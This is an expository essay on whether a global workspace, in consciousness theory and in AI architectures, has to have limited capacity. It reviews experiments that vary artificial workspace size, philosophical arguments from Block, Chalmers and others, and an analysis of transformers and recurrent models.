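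One reason to broadcast is that it is hard to predict which modules can help, and one reason to take steps in order is that some operations depend on others. Neither reason requires limiting the workspace to one item, and some steps need two results at once. To work out (3 × 4) + (5 × 6), two modules can multiply at the same time, but the adding module needs both 12 and 30. A workspace with room for two items can broadcast both products in one cycle and the sum in the next. A workspace with room for one needs three cycles, and the adding module has to store 12 until 30 arrives. In the Conscious Turing Machine, every module stores every broadcast, so the one-item workspace depends on a very large memory elsewhere.

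Limiting the workspace to one content is more useful when the alternatives are unrelated. Suppose the workspace holds both "Where can I get fuel?" and a passenger's question about who directed a film. If memory, navigation and planning can each work on only one question at a time and choose at random, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all three choose the same one. Navigation might wait for the location of a filling station while memory searched for the director's name. If the workspace held only one question, all three would work on it.

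But the modules could also work together if both questions stayed in the workspace and a label gave one question priority. Coordination would then require one content to have priority, which is a weaker condition than the workspace holding only one content. The modules don't need to coordinate at all if different ones can deal with the two questions separately, as the online shop does with its orders.

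Blum and Blum say they gave their machine a capacity of one for simplicity. In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), an earlier version of their 2022 paper, they write that a small number of items matters for focusing attention, and that they chose one to emphasise this. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020), they had observed that a one-item store can imitate some aspects of a larger one if a few items take turns in it. A larger store can also imitate a one-item store by giving each of its items priority in turn.

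## Experiments that change the size of an artificial workspace

The need for coordination doesn't determine how large a workspace should be, but engineers can test this by building workspaces of different sizes. If limiting capacity helps, performance should rise with size up to a point and then fall. If performance levels off instead of falling, the workspace has to be large enough but doesn't need to be kept small.

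A fair test changes only the size of the workspace. The larger system shouldn't have more parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training, and each version should be trained separately so that it can adapt to its size. "Size" can mean the number of slots, the length of the list of numbers in each slot, or how many modules may write to the workspace at once. The number of slots is closest to capacity in the sense of how many separate contents the workspace can hold. A longer list might hold several contents, or one content in more detail.

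### Modules that share a few slots

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. They took networks whose modules normally exchange information in pairs and gave them a shared workspace instead. Some of these networks were transformers, in which each position counts as a module.

The modules write to the workspace and read from it through the same kind of attention that a transformer uses. In the write step, each slot *j* uses a query *q*, computed from its current content, to read the keys *e* and values *v* of all the modules *k*:

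$$a_{jk} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot e_k / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q_j \cdot e_i / \sqrt{d})} \qquad m_j \leftarrow \sum_k a_{jk}\, v_k$$

Here *m* is the slot's content and *d* is the length of the keys. A gate then blends the new content with the old. In the read step, each module queries the slots in the same way and adds what it reads to its state *h*:

$$s_{kj} = \frac{\exp(\hat q_k \cdot \hat e_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(\hat q_k \cdot \hat e_i / \sqrt{d})} \qquad h_k \leftarrow h_k + \sum_j s_{kj}\, \hat v_j$$

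The hats mark queries, keys and values that belong to the read step.

Modules compete because the write weights for each slot add up to one. Suppose three modules match a slot with scores of 2, 1 and 0, after division by √*d*. Under soft competition their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so all three contribute. Under hard competition, only the *k* best-scoring modules may write. If *k* is 2, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The competition is winner-take-all only if *k* is 1.

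A narrow workspace reduces computation. In one task, Goyal and colleagues divided each image into 256 patches and used a workspace with eight slots. Direct exchange among all the patches takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 comparisons. Writing to eight slots and reading them back takes 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096, a sixteenth as many. With 256 slots, the workspace would need twice as many comparisons as direct exchange, so the reduction comes from having few slots.

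### Too few slots and too many

Goyal and colleagues varied the number of workspace slots in a network that watches balls bouncing in a box and predicts how they will move. They started with SCOFF, an existing modular network, and replaced its direct exchange with workspaces of five sizes. One measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 when the network separates the balls from one another perfectly and about 0 when it does no better than chance.

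| Workspace | Separation of the balls (higher is better) | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct exchange) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

We would expect this pattern if the limit is useful, and none of the other systems discussed here shows it. A difference in parameter count is unlikely to explain it, because all the slots share the same weight matrices and adding a slot adds few or no parameters.

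However, the separation score falls by only 0.024 from five slots to eight, then by 0.540 from eight to ten. If extra slots gradually weakened the competition, the score would probably fall more steadily. Training may have gone badly at ten slots. The best size may also depend on the scene, because the dataset has versions with four balls and with six to eight. The result doesn't support a capacity of one, since the network with two slots did worse than the network with no workspace.

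Goyal and colleagues found little difference between hard and soft competition on videos in which objects slide around a grid and cover one another. The task was to identify which of 36 squares a target object ended up in. Accuracy was 71.3 per cent with soft competition and 71.1 per cent with hard competition, in which five modules could write to the workspace. An ordinary transformer scored 70.8 per cent. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. The workspace was also barely narrower than its input, with eight slots for a video that entered the transformer as ten positions.

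The same comparison included a transformer with separate parameters for each layer, whereas the ordinary transformer reused one set across all layers. The version with separate parameters scored 70.2 per cent, so extra parameters alone didn't help. This is a partial control, because Goyal and colleagues did not match the total number of parameters between the workspace models and the other models.

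### Longer lists of numbers

*Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of sizes, but its workspace was a single list of numbers. The agent moved through simulated copies of real buildings, looking for the source of a sound, such as a dripping sink. The sound often stopped before the agent arrived. One module processed images and another sound. An attention mechanism set how much of each entered the workspace. The workspace's content then went back to both modules at the next step.

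Dossa and colleagues trained agents with workspaces of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers to imitate a program that already had the route, with five training runs at each size. The agents reached the target about 80 per cent of the time at every size except 256, where some runs went badly. The researchers suspect that those runs were outliers. A conventional recurrent network with the same memory size but no broadcast or selective attention was less reliable when the memory was small, and caught up as it grew.

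So the workspace design performed better under a tight limit, but the limit didn't improve performance, since an agent with 512 numbers did about as well as one with 32. Dossa and colleagues conclude that the task needs little short-term memory and is a poor test of capacity. They tuned each design separately at each size but did not match total parameters, and the workspace agent had attention layers that the other agent lacked.

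The size of the workspace changed how the agents used their attention. Agents with small workspaces learned to mix sight and sound, and shifted between them over time. In agents with the largest workspace, attention was closer to all or nothing and hardly changed after the start of a search. One might expect the opposite if a tight limit produced winner-take-all selection.

Sun, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), in *Associative Transformer*, challenge the early slot experiments more directly. They argue that the design by Goyal and colleagues uses its parameters inefficiently and often fails at harder reasoning about relations between objects. They report that their network, which has 32 or 128 slots, beats the earlier design on Sort-of-CLEVR, a test with questions about coloured shapes. This suggests that having more than eight slots is not harmful in general.

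Part of the conflict comes from how one measures size. For the questions about shapes, Goyal and colleagues used eight slots, each as wide as the network's 256-number representations, for a total of 2,048 numbers. Sun and colleagues used 32 slots of 32 numbers each, for a total of 1,024, so their workspace had four times as many slots but half as many numbers.

The competition for entry is also different. Their network pools patches from a whole batch of training images, so patches from different images compete, and only the best-matching ones update the memory. For one set of small photographs, a batch of 512 images supplies about 32,800 patches, of which 512 get through, an average of one per image. The memory stays fixed during testing, so it holds patterns learned in training, whereas a workspace in Baars's sense holds whatever matters at the moment. When Sun and colleagues switched off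 the competitive attention during testing, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on three of five tasks, and by 1.4 and 1.7 points on the other two.

Each workspace layer adds only 0.45 million parameters to this network, and a version with six layers outperformed a standard image transformer with twelve, so extra parameters can't explain the improvement. But Sun and colleagues chose a bottleneck size for each dataset, from 64 to 512 patches, and those choices don't show whether a wider bottleneck would have done worse on the same task.

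### Removing slots from a trained agent

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, reduced the workspace capacity of agents that had already learned their task. Each agent operated in a small grid world and had a workspace with four slots of 16 numbers each. It saw two cues, a colour and a type of object, and had to report each one later. Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and then tested them with four, two and no slots.

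The agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5 per cent of episodes with four slots, 28.1 per cent with two and 0 per cent with none. The last result follows from the design, because the cues could reach the rest of the agent only through the workspace. Comparison agents without a workspace never received the cues either, so their near-chance scores don't show that a workspace is better than another kind of memory.

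The failure with two slots is more interesting, since two slots should be enough for two cues. The agents may have failed because they had learned to read four slots and had no chance to adapt to two. Later inputs may also have pushed the cues out, because the workspace puts each new item in the first empty slot and overwrites the first slot once all are full. In a separate test with distracting inputs, a cue survived four distractors in the four-slot workspace but was gone by the second distractor in the two-slot version.

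Phua notes that this design limits capacity without making contents compete for entry. Two slots might have been enough if a rule had kept distractors out, so a small store may need selective entry more than a large one does. Phua never gave the agents more than four slots, so the experiments don't test the harmful effects of too much capacity.

### What a shared channel does at a fixed size

Much of the other evidence for built-in workspaces comes from comparing systems with and without one. These comparisons can show that a workspace helps, but not that the benefit depends on a small capacity.

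In one example of specialisation, Goyal and colleagues trained a transformer with four internal mechanisms to draw rows of handwritten digits. When the mechanisms exchanged information directly, one of them was active for every pixel. With a shared workspace, one mechanism handled the digits and two others handled different parts of the background. In another experiment, networks learned one Atari game and then a second. Across 36 pairs of games, the median score with a workspace was 1.13 times the score without one on the first game and 1.11 times on the second. Goyal and colleagues attribute the higher scores to better transfer of skills and less interference between the games.

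They also tested two simpler explanations on the questions about coloured shapes. A transformer that performed its ordinary attention step twice in each layer did worse than one with a workspace, so an extra round of communication wasn't enough. Wiping the workspace at every layer made learning much slower, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from keeping contents over time, something a large store could also do.

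*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) studied generalisation with a system that adds two numbers by repeated counting. To compute 3 + 2, the system puts 2 into a workspace of ten numbers, runs an "add one" module three times, and sends the 5 to an output module. A trained router sets how much each module contributes to the workspace at every step. The router could have mixed the modules, but it learned to use essentially one at a time, in the right order.

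The simplest version, which received the digits as ready-made codes, got every test sum right. A version that read images of handwritten digits scored 90 per cent. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen also left some instructions, such as "add 8", out of training. The simple version then generalised better than a transformer and another standard network in every condition but one, and it had fewer parameters than either.

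The workspace system had fewer parameters than its rivals, so a higher parameter count can't explain its better results. But its designers had built in the "add one" operation, while the rivals had to learn arithmetic from examples. The experiment shows that a router can learn to coordinate existing modules through a shared channel, but not how much the channel helped compared with the ready-made module. The workspace stayed at ten numbers throughout, so the test doesn't show the effect of changing its size.

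He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, looked more closely at what modules do with a broadcast. They built a small language model with 6.9 million parameters that answers questions about short lists of facts. One module can read who holds each object, and another can read where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine information from both modules, which are linked only by the workspace. Four such models answered 98 per cent of these questions correctly. Switching the workspace off lowered their accuracy by between 69 and 78 percentage points on these questions, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one module.

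He and Wu then replaced a message in the workspace with one from a different set of facts. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other set of facts, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the replacement message carries the finished answer, the model should say "kitchen". If it carries Bill's name and the receiving module looks Bill up in its own facts, the model should say "hospital". The models gave the second kind of answer in 97 per cent of cases, so the receiving module was combining the broadcast message with its own facts.

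This coordination didn't depend on competition. Normally the modules compete for a share of the broadcast, which is a weighted mixture of their messages. In other versions, He and Wu gave every module a fixed, equal share, and the receiving modules still used the broadcast in the same way. Modules that sent each other messages directly also used those messages in this way. He and Wu leave capacity limits for later experiments.

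How the designers divided the information did matter. In another version, one module could read all the facts, and the output stage could read the workspace directly. Two models of this kind answered every test question correctly, but when He and Wu blanked out everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. This shows that a trained system may make little use of a narrow workspace, even when its designers build one in.

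*GSM* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison between sharing and narrowness in a much larger system, although it doesn't present that system as a global workspace. Its language models have between 1.5 billion and 30 billion parameters. An encoder searches the whole preceding text and condenses what it finds into a shared state of fixed size. Every layer of the decoder, the part that produces the next token, reads that state, so the computation needed for reading doesn't grow with the length of the text.

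Zheng and colleagues compared these models with versions of an efficient design from the company DeepSeek, matched for size and training budget. In the DeepSeek design, each decoder layer reads the same number of entries as in the shared-state models, but the decoder has to select them itself. One layer searches the whole text, and some later layers revise the selection within a shared pool of candidates. The shared-state models had similar average scores on ten tasks at the smallest size and slightly higher ones at the two larger sizes, with one training run for each. They also ran faster and needed less memory. These savings come from sharing one ready-made state across layers, so the decoder doesn't have to search for entries. The encoder still keeps a record of the full text, so the fixed-size state relies on a larger store.

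Sharing can also spread errors. When Phua added random noise to the four-slot workspace, noise about 4 per cent as strong as the signal reduced correct reports from 100 to 75 per cent. Standard methods for making networks more robust barely helped. Agents that also had a module for monitoring their own state stayed above 80 per cent even when the noise was half as strong as the signal. They remained robust when Phua switched that module off, so something else about their design or training must have helped protect them.

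## Whether limited capacity is essential to the theory

Experiments on artificial workspaces can help an engineer choose a size for a particular task, but they can't settle whether a very large workspace would still be a global workspace.

Suppose a system sent thousands of contents to all its modules at once. Some theorists would deny that it had a workspace, because they define a workspace as having limited capacity. Others expect that any system that selects its contents and keeps them consistent will end up with only a few. A third group regards the workspace's small capacity as a feature of brains that machines need not share.

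### How small the human limit is

Workspace theorists usually say that the human workspace holds one content at a time. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of expert responses to a study of the language model Claude, Dehaene and Naccache write that the human workspace can attend to only "one representation at a time". They say that working memory, which keeps information in mind for a few seconds, holds three or four items.

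Both figures can be right if the items enter the workspace in turn. At five to ten broadcasts a second, each of four items could return every 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. A person could then use any of them at short notice, even though the workspace held only one at a time.

The count also depends on what we group together, as with 1066, which is four digits or one date. According to lecture slides by Dehaene (2026), only "a single coalition of processors" feeds the workspace at any moment. Suppose one coalition supplies a friend's face, voice and name. The workspace then holds one content if we count people and three if we count each module's contribution. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports about 25 active concepts in part of a language model by one count, but only about six unrelated words by another.

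Some things that might be in the workspace never appear in people's reports. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of a speaker whose wish to impress colleagues affects a whole talk without being constantly in mind. If that wish is in the workspace, the workspace holds more than the speaker would report.

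Schwitzgebel also discusses Daniel Dennett's view that contents can be available to more or fewer processes, just as people can be more or less famous. With some visual illusions, people say that one object looks smaller than another but open their fingers equally wide to pick up either, so the mistaken size affects their speech without affecting their grip. If contents often reach some processes but not others, we can't say how many a workspace holds until we decide how many modules a content has to reach to count as being in it.

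### Sperling's letters and the overflow dispute

In 1960, the psychologist George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. When he asked for the whole grid, they could report only about four letters. On other trials, he played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared to tell people which row to report. They could name about three of the four letters in that row.

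Nobody knew in advance which row the tone would indicate, so each row was a fair sample of the grid. If people could report three quarters of any row, about nine of the twelve letters must still have been available when the tone sounded. If they had already picked four letters at random and lost the rest, they would have named only 4 × 4/12, or about 1.3, letters from the chosen row on average.

The philosopher Ned Block used this result in 2007 to argue that experience overflows access, meaning that people experience more than they can access. Participants say they saw all the letters, and their answers after the tone show that they retained detailed information about most of them. But working memory holds only about four items. Block concludes that people can consciously experience letters that never reach the workspace.

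Workspace theorists reply that the letters were available but not yet conscious. A brief sensory store held them, and the tone directed attention to one row, whose letters then entered the workspace. Before the tone, people were conscious of a grid of letters and perhaps a few particular ones. Schwitzgebel describes two ideas that support this reply. People can perceive the gist of a scene and know that it contains details without experiencing those details. They may also assume they were already conscious of whatever they find when they check, like someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door.

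Schwitzgebel points out that the opposite mistake is also possible, since a person who can't remember how their feet felt two minutes ago may still have felt them. Reports and memories of experience come from the processes in dispute, so it is hard to use them to decide between rich experience and a brief sensory store.

Block's argument depends on the workspace being small. If twelve letters could enter at once, people could report the whole grid, and there would be no gap between what they seem to see and what they can report. The dispute is about whether the limit on access is also a limit on experience. If Block is right, we can infer little about how much a person experiences from the small size of the workspace.

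### The limit as part of the definition

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani et al., 2022) defines the workspace as a shared space of "fixed capacity". But a fixed capacity can be large. A stricter definition has to specify what the workspace is small relative to.

In a 2023 report on consciousness in AI, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed indicators, features that make a system a better candidate for consciousness according to some scientific theory. Four come from global workspace theory: specialised modules that work in parallel, a limited-capacity workspace, broadcast to all modules, and attention that depends on the current state of the workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) quote the second indicator in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, and it includes "a bottleneck in information flow and a selective attention mechanism". Butlin,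 Long and others argued for the indicator method again in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026.

Butlin and colleagues call a workspace limited if its capacity is smaller than the combined capacity of the modules that feed it. By this definition, a workspace with room for 4,000 contents is limited if its modules can supply 5,000, while one with room for four is not limited if its modules can supply only four in total. They include the limit because it makes sharing efficient, forces the system to learn compact representations that work across different senses, and creates a need for attention.

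One argument for including limited capacity in the definition is that too many things would otherwise count as workspaces. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* makes this criticism of the theory, pointing out that the bloodstream pools hormones and other signals and carries them around the body. The air likewise carries speech to everyone within earshot. If sharing information widely were enough, both would be global workspaces.

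Requiring a small capacity doesn't exclude the air in a crowded room, though. One loud voice can drown out the rest, so the air has both limited capacity and competition for entry, like Baars's hall of experts with megaphones. The bloodstream is easier to exclude, because hormones don't normally have to compete to enter it. But that reason concerns competition rather than capacity, and a large store can have competition for entry too.

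Limited capacity can also be evidence that there is only one workspace. In their response to the Claude study, Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Long distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified "stream" that shares mechanisms for entry and use. Information about arithmetic and poetry might both be accessible, but through separate mechanisms. If adding one pushed out the other, they would have to share something. A unified stream might not show this displacement, however, because it could be so large that nobody had filled it.

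This group writes that many of the theory's architectural requirements "may be idiosyncratic to humans", and says it is not particularly concerned about whether language models meet them all.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini deny that consciousness requires limited capacity. They imagine a person whose working memory expands from seven items to ten thousand. In their view, the person would remain conscious and become "superconscious", or conscious of vastly more.

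The thought experiment is a good argument against requiring a human-sized workspace, but it doesn't refute Butlin and colleagues' condition. Ten thousand items is still a limited capacity if the person's modules can produce more than that. To test the condition, the example would need a workspace at least as large as the combined capacity of its modules. The example also relies on an intuition about whether the person would stay conscious and leaves open whether the rest of the brain could use ten thousand items at once.

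Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own conditions still require representations to compete for entry through a bottleneck. One of their designs shows how this can work with a large workspace. In each round, a function selects 50 items, ten from perception and 40 from the system's beliefs, desires and plans, and only these can enter the workspace. If all of them entered and none left, the workspace would hold 10,000 items after 200 rounds. They also describe an optional step that keeps only the best 50, for anyone who thinks a workspace must be small.

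They add that a workspace of any size could provide efficient sharing, useful representations and attention. The claim about efficiency is too strong, because in Goyal and colleagues' design a workspace with as many slots as modules would be no more efficient than direct exchange between modules.

### The limit as a consequence of selection

The limit may instead result from how a workspace selects its contents. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* argues that modules process a great deal in parallel, but coherent interaction with the world requires a serial output, so some mechanism has to select the most relevant information and prevent interference. Baars similarly derived small capacity from the need for consistency.

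In the neuronal version of the theory, inhibition prevents several ignitions from happening at once, according to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*. The workspace might have enough neurons for many contents, but the winning content would keep the others out.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the human case the other way round. They say limited storage creates a bottleneck, which "drives the need for selective attention". On their account, a system given more storage should become less selective. If selection instead causes the limit, the extra storage should stay empty.

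Dossa and colleagues' agents are the closest thing to a test. Selection did not become less strict in the largest workspaces, but each workspace was a single list of numbers, so this is weak evidence about a store with many separate slots.

The argument from serial output is incomplete because serial output requires a choice before the last step but doesn't determine how many facts should be available while the choice is being made. A person can say only one word at a time, for example, but may use a dozen facts to choose it. The argument from consistency is also incomplete, since compatible contents compete too, as in the attentional blink.

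### The limit as a fact about brains

David Chalmers (2023) gives the simplest argument for separating limited capacity from global workspace theory. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, he writes that it is "not obvious" that an AI system needs a limited-capacity workspace to be conscious. Human brains need a selective clearing-house because too much information would overload them. A machine with higher capacity could make large amounts of information available to many subsystems, and might be conscious of much more than people are.

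Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini keep the workspace and remove the limit on its size, while Chalmers suggests that a high-capacity system would need no special workspace at all. However, Chalmers is not confident that consciousness can do without a workspace. As a very rough estimate, he says it would be reasonable to give a probability of at least one in three to the claim that consciousness requires one.

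Miller and Buschman (2015), in *Working Memory Capacity*, suggest that brain rhythms limit how much working memory can hold. Neurons that oscillate together can communicate, so the brain can form temporary networks without growing new connections, but only a few thoughts fit into each wave. For example, a 100-millisecond wave would have room for four thoughts if each needed 25 milliseconds to stay separate. A computer that doesn't use rhythms to keep its contents apart would not have this limit. Miller and Buschman present this as a theory, and note that nobody has confirmed why working memory is limited.

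*The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* likewise describes a bottleneck that comes from neural architecture. But the inhibition between workspace neurons fits two explanations equally well. Brains may have evolved it because selecting one content is useful, or it may be a feature of their wiring that makes selection stricter than necessary.

Not every cause of the limit is biological. Feng and colleagues' simulations of cross-talk did not depend on living cells, so a machine whose tasks share pathways should have the same problem.

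Schwitzgebel argues that even if a workspace accounts for consciousness in every human, or in every vertebrate, that would not prove it does so in every possible conscious system. Octopuses, whose nervous systems are spread through their bodies and often work quite independently, may already be organised differently. The same problem applies to capacity. In humans, wide broadcast and a small workspace occur together, so we can't tell from human evidence alone whether a system with wide broadcast and a large workspace would lack anything important.

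### Widening a workspace from 1 to 4,000 contents

To see what such a system would stop doing well, suppose 20 modules share a workspace and each receives everything in it. The strongest of 5,000 candidates get in, and nothing else changes as the workspace grows. As in the earlier examples, each module reads one content at a time and takes 10 milliseconds to read it.

| | 1 content | 4 contents | 4,000 contents |
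|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that might contradict each other | 0 | 6 | 7,998,000 |
| Chance that three modules choose the same content at random | 100% | 6% | 1 in 16 million |
| Time for a module to read everything | 10 ms | 40 ms | 40 s |
| Share of candidates kept out | 99.98% | 99.92% | 20% |

As the workspace's capacity grows, the first function it loses is settling conflicts. Once it has room for two contents, "take the exit" and "stay on the motorway" can both enter and reach the modules that steer the car, so limited capacity no longer forces a choice between them. A separate selector, such as the basal ganglia, could still choose between the plans, but it could do so just as well with 4,000 contents in the workspace as with four.

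Coordination weakens in two stages as the workspace holds more contents. First, three modules choosing among four unrelated problems will rarely pick the same one by chance. Labeling one problem as the priority solves this for any number of problems, as long as every module can find the label quickly. Second, above 20 contents, the modules fall behind because reading everything takes longer than the 200 milliseconds of a slow broadcast.

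Checking 4,000 contents would take two seconds, even if each check took a twentieth as long as a full reading. If one in ten passed, reading those in full would take another four seconds. A machine that read 200 times faster could read all 4,000 in 200 milliseconds without a filter, so Chalmers is right that this part of the limit depends on the hardware.

Contradictions become more likely as a workspace holds more contents, but there is no fixed number at which coherence fails. If any two contents had a one-in-a-million chance of contradicting each other, four contents would almost never include a contradiction, while 4,000 would include about eight on average. The system could prevent this by comparing each new content with the 3,999 already there, or by building all of them into a single model of the scene. Either method could keep a large workspace coherent, but coherence would then no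 longer depend on the workspace being small.

Cross-talk depends on how the workspace stores its contents. Dehaene and Naccache note that language models can pack many concepts into the same units without interference, provided that the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Suppose the workspace is a list of 10,000 numbers, and each content is a random direction of length 1 in that space. When a module checks for one content, it receives a signal of 1 if the content is present, plus noise from the others. With *k* contents, the noise has a typical size of

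$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{10{,}000}}$$

With four contents, the noise is about 0.02, which is negligible. With 4,000 it is 0.63, and a module that took any signal above 0.5 to mean the content was present would be wrong about a fifth of the time. Giving each content its own slot would remove the noise, but the modules would then have to read 4,000 slots.

A very large workspace would also stop sorting important information from unimportant, a function that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list among the main uses of consciousness. If one candidate in 5,000 gets in, its presence signals to every module that it matters, but that signal becomes very weak if 4,000 of the 5,000 get in. This loss depends on the proportion admitted, so a mind whose modules produced four million candidates could admit 4,000 and be as selective as one that admitted five out of 5,000.

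## Looking for a single shared stage in a transformer

A transformer passes information between thousands of positions at once, and nobody designed it to have a global workspace. We can still look in its wiring for a stage that does the same work. Such a stage would have to meet three conditions:

- Passage: information has to cross the stage to get from the parts that produce it to the parts that use it. If we could delete the stage and the information would still arrive, the stage fails.
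- Exclusion: the stage is narrow enough that one content keeps others out.
- Broadcast: all the parts can read whatever has entered.

A ferry that is an island's only link to the mainland meets the passage condition, and if it carries one car at a time, it also meets the exclusion condition. But it doesn't broadcast, because each car goes to only one address.

To compare the candidates in a transformer, suppose a model has 60 layers with 64 attention heads each and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers at every position, and it is processing a text of 4,000 positions.

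### Attention heads and residual streams

Attention heads are the obvious place to look for competition, because positions compete for a share of each head's weight. But every head makes its own selection at every position, so a single pass through the text involves

$$4{,}000 \times 60 \times 64 = 15{,}360{,}000$$

separate selections. Each affects only one head at one position. If a head at the last position gives most of its weight to "fuel", the other 63 heads in that layer can still read "appointment", "film" or anything else. The same head also chooses afresh at every other position. This resembles 15 million local elections with no national result. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for assessing AI consciousness, conclude that attention of this kind involves no genuine competition for a limited resource.

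The residual stream looks more like a workspace, since every layer reads from and adds to it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that attention heads compress information into parts of the stream that all later layers can read, though only within a single forward pass. But each position has its own stream. If we deleted the stream at position 2,000, heads at position 4,000 could still read from position 1,000, so no single stream meets the passage condition.

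All 4,000 streams together do meet it, because whatever the first 30 layers have computed has to travel through them to reach layer 31. But the streams contain 4,000 × 8,192 numbers at that point, or about 33 million, as many as at the first layer, so nothing in the wiring forces the model to leave anything out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the case for the residual stream as a workspace weak for this reason, and because the stream doesn't broadcast back to the modules.

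The stream carries information in only one direction. Layers 21 to 60 can use a result that layer 20 has added, but layers 1 to 20 have already run at that position. In a brain, by contrast, the workspace can send content back to the visual areas that supplied it.

### The next token

After the last layer, the program uses only the final state at the last position to choose the next token. This state is a bottleneck because everything that influences the choice has to fit into its 8,192 numbers. But only the step that scores the vocabulary uses it, so it is more like the input to a speech module than a message to the whole system.

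The chosen token is the single winner from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the program draws it at random according to the probabilities, the draw follows the same rule as the Blums' tournament. The chosen token then enters the first layer at the next position, and all 60 layers can use it.

The token also has very little capacity. A choice among 100,000 options carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. At 16 bits per number, the 8,192 numbers in the final state take up 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as many.

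Later positions in a transformer read the key-value cache as well as the token just produced. Without the cache, the token would be the only route from one position to the next, which would be an even tighter bottleneck than the one Baars described. Suppose the model processes the message from the driver who is low on fuel and late for an appointment, and by layer 20 it has inferred that there is a filling station beside the meeting place. Its reply begins with "You", which doesn't convey that fact, but a head in layer 21 or above at the next position can still read the fact from the cache.

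In the standard design, the keys that a position adds to the cache in each layer are together as long as the residual stream, and so are the values. One position therefore adds

$$2 \times 60 \times 8{,}192 = 983{,}040$$

numbers to the cache, or 15.7 million bits, alongside the 17 bits of the token. After 4,000 positions the cache takes up nearly 8 gigabytes. Many models save memory by letting several heads share keys and values, but their caches still grow with the text.

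The cache is a second route for results, alongside the text, because it lets them reach later positions without appearing as words. It adds no information about the world, since the text determines everything the model can use. The program could throw the cache away, run the model over the same tokens again and get the same cache back, apart from rounding errors. The recomputed results would still reach later positions without appearing as words.

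This second route leads only to higher layers. A result from layer 50 can reach layers 51 to 60 at later positions, but it can reach layer 10 only by affecting which token the program chooses. If each step of a calculation took five layers, the model could chain at most twelve steps before it had to output a token. For longer chains, the token does meet the passage condition. Dehaene and Naccache likewise describe producing successive tokens as a loop that links a model's current contents to its past and future ones.

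The loop is still a poor match for a small workspace, because a new winner doesn't remove the old ones. By the end of the text there are 4,000 winners, and Dehaene and Naccache note that all of them are equally and jointly available to attention. A token that loses at one position can also win at the next. Each winner is only a word or piece of a word, often something like "the", so it may take a dozen contests to state one finding.

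### Models with a fixed memory

A recurrent network closes the way round the token by doing without a cache. It keeps a state *s* of fixed size, and at each position it updates the state from the new input *x* and computes an output *y* from it. In Mamba, a family of recurrent language models, each layer does this roughly as follows:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

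*A* sets how much of the old state survives, *B* sets how much of the new input enters, and *C* and *D* set how much the state and the input, respectively, contribute to the output. If *A* were always 0.9, a stored item would fade to 35 per cent of its strength after ten tokens. Mamba computes these settings from the input, so it can learn to keep important words in the state and leave out filler.

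Everything the network retains about the earlier text must pass from one position to the next through these states, so they meet the passage condition. But they can be large. If each of 60 layers had a state of 100,000 numbers, the network would carry forward 6 million numbers. The illustrative transformer's cache would exceed that at the seventh position, but 6 million numbers could still represent a great many contents.

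Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested where Mamba models keep the intermediate results of their reasoning. They used the Jacobian lens, a method for finding which words a model's internal activity disposes it to produce, and scored from 0 to 1 how reliably it ranked a known intermediate concept near the top of the vocabulary. In Mamba-2, the recurrent states scored higher than the residual stream on all six kinds of task, with 0.795 against 0.460 on problems that depend on the order of arithmetic operations. On multi-step questions, reading both together scored 0.679, better than either alone. When the prompt was a list of 80 words, the states often still carried earlier words whose visibility in the residual stream had changed.

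These results fit the architecture, since each token has its own residual stream and the state has to carry information from earlier tokens. They are weaker evidence that the rest of the network uses what the state contains. Wang and Reid tested this by editing concepts inside the models and checking whether the answers changed. For example, if a model has to identify Brazil before naming the language spoken there, replacing Brazil with Mexico should change the answer from "Portuguese" to "Spanish". After such edits, a model often output the new concept, such as "Mexico", instead of the answer that follows from it.

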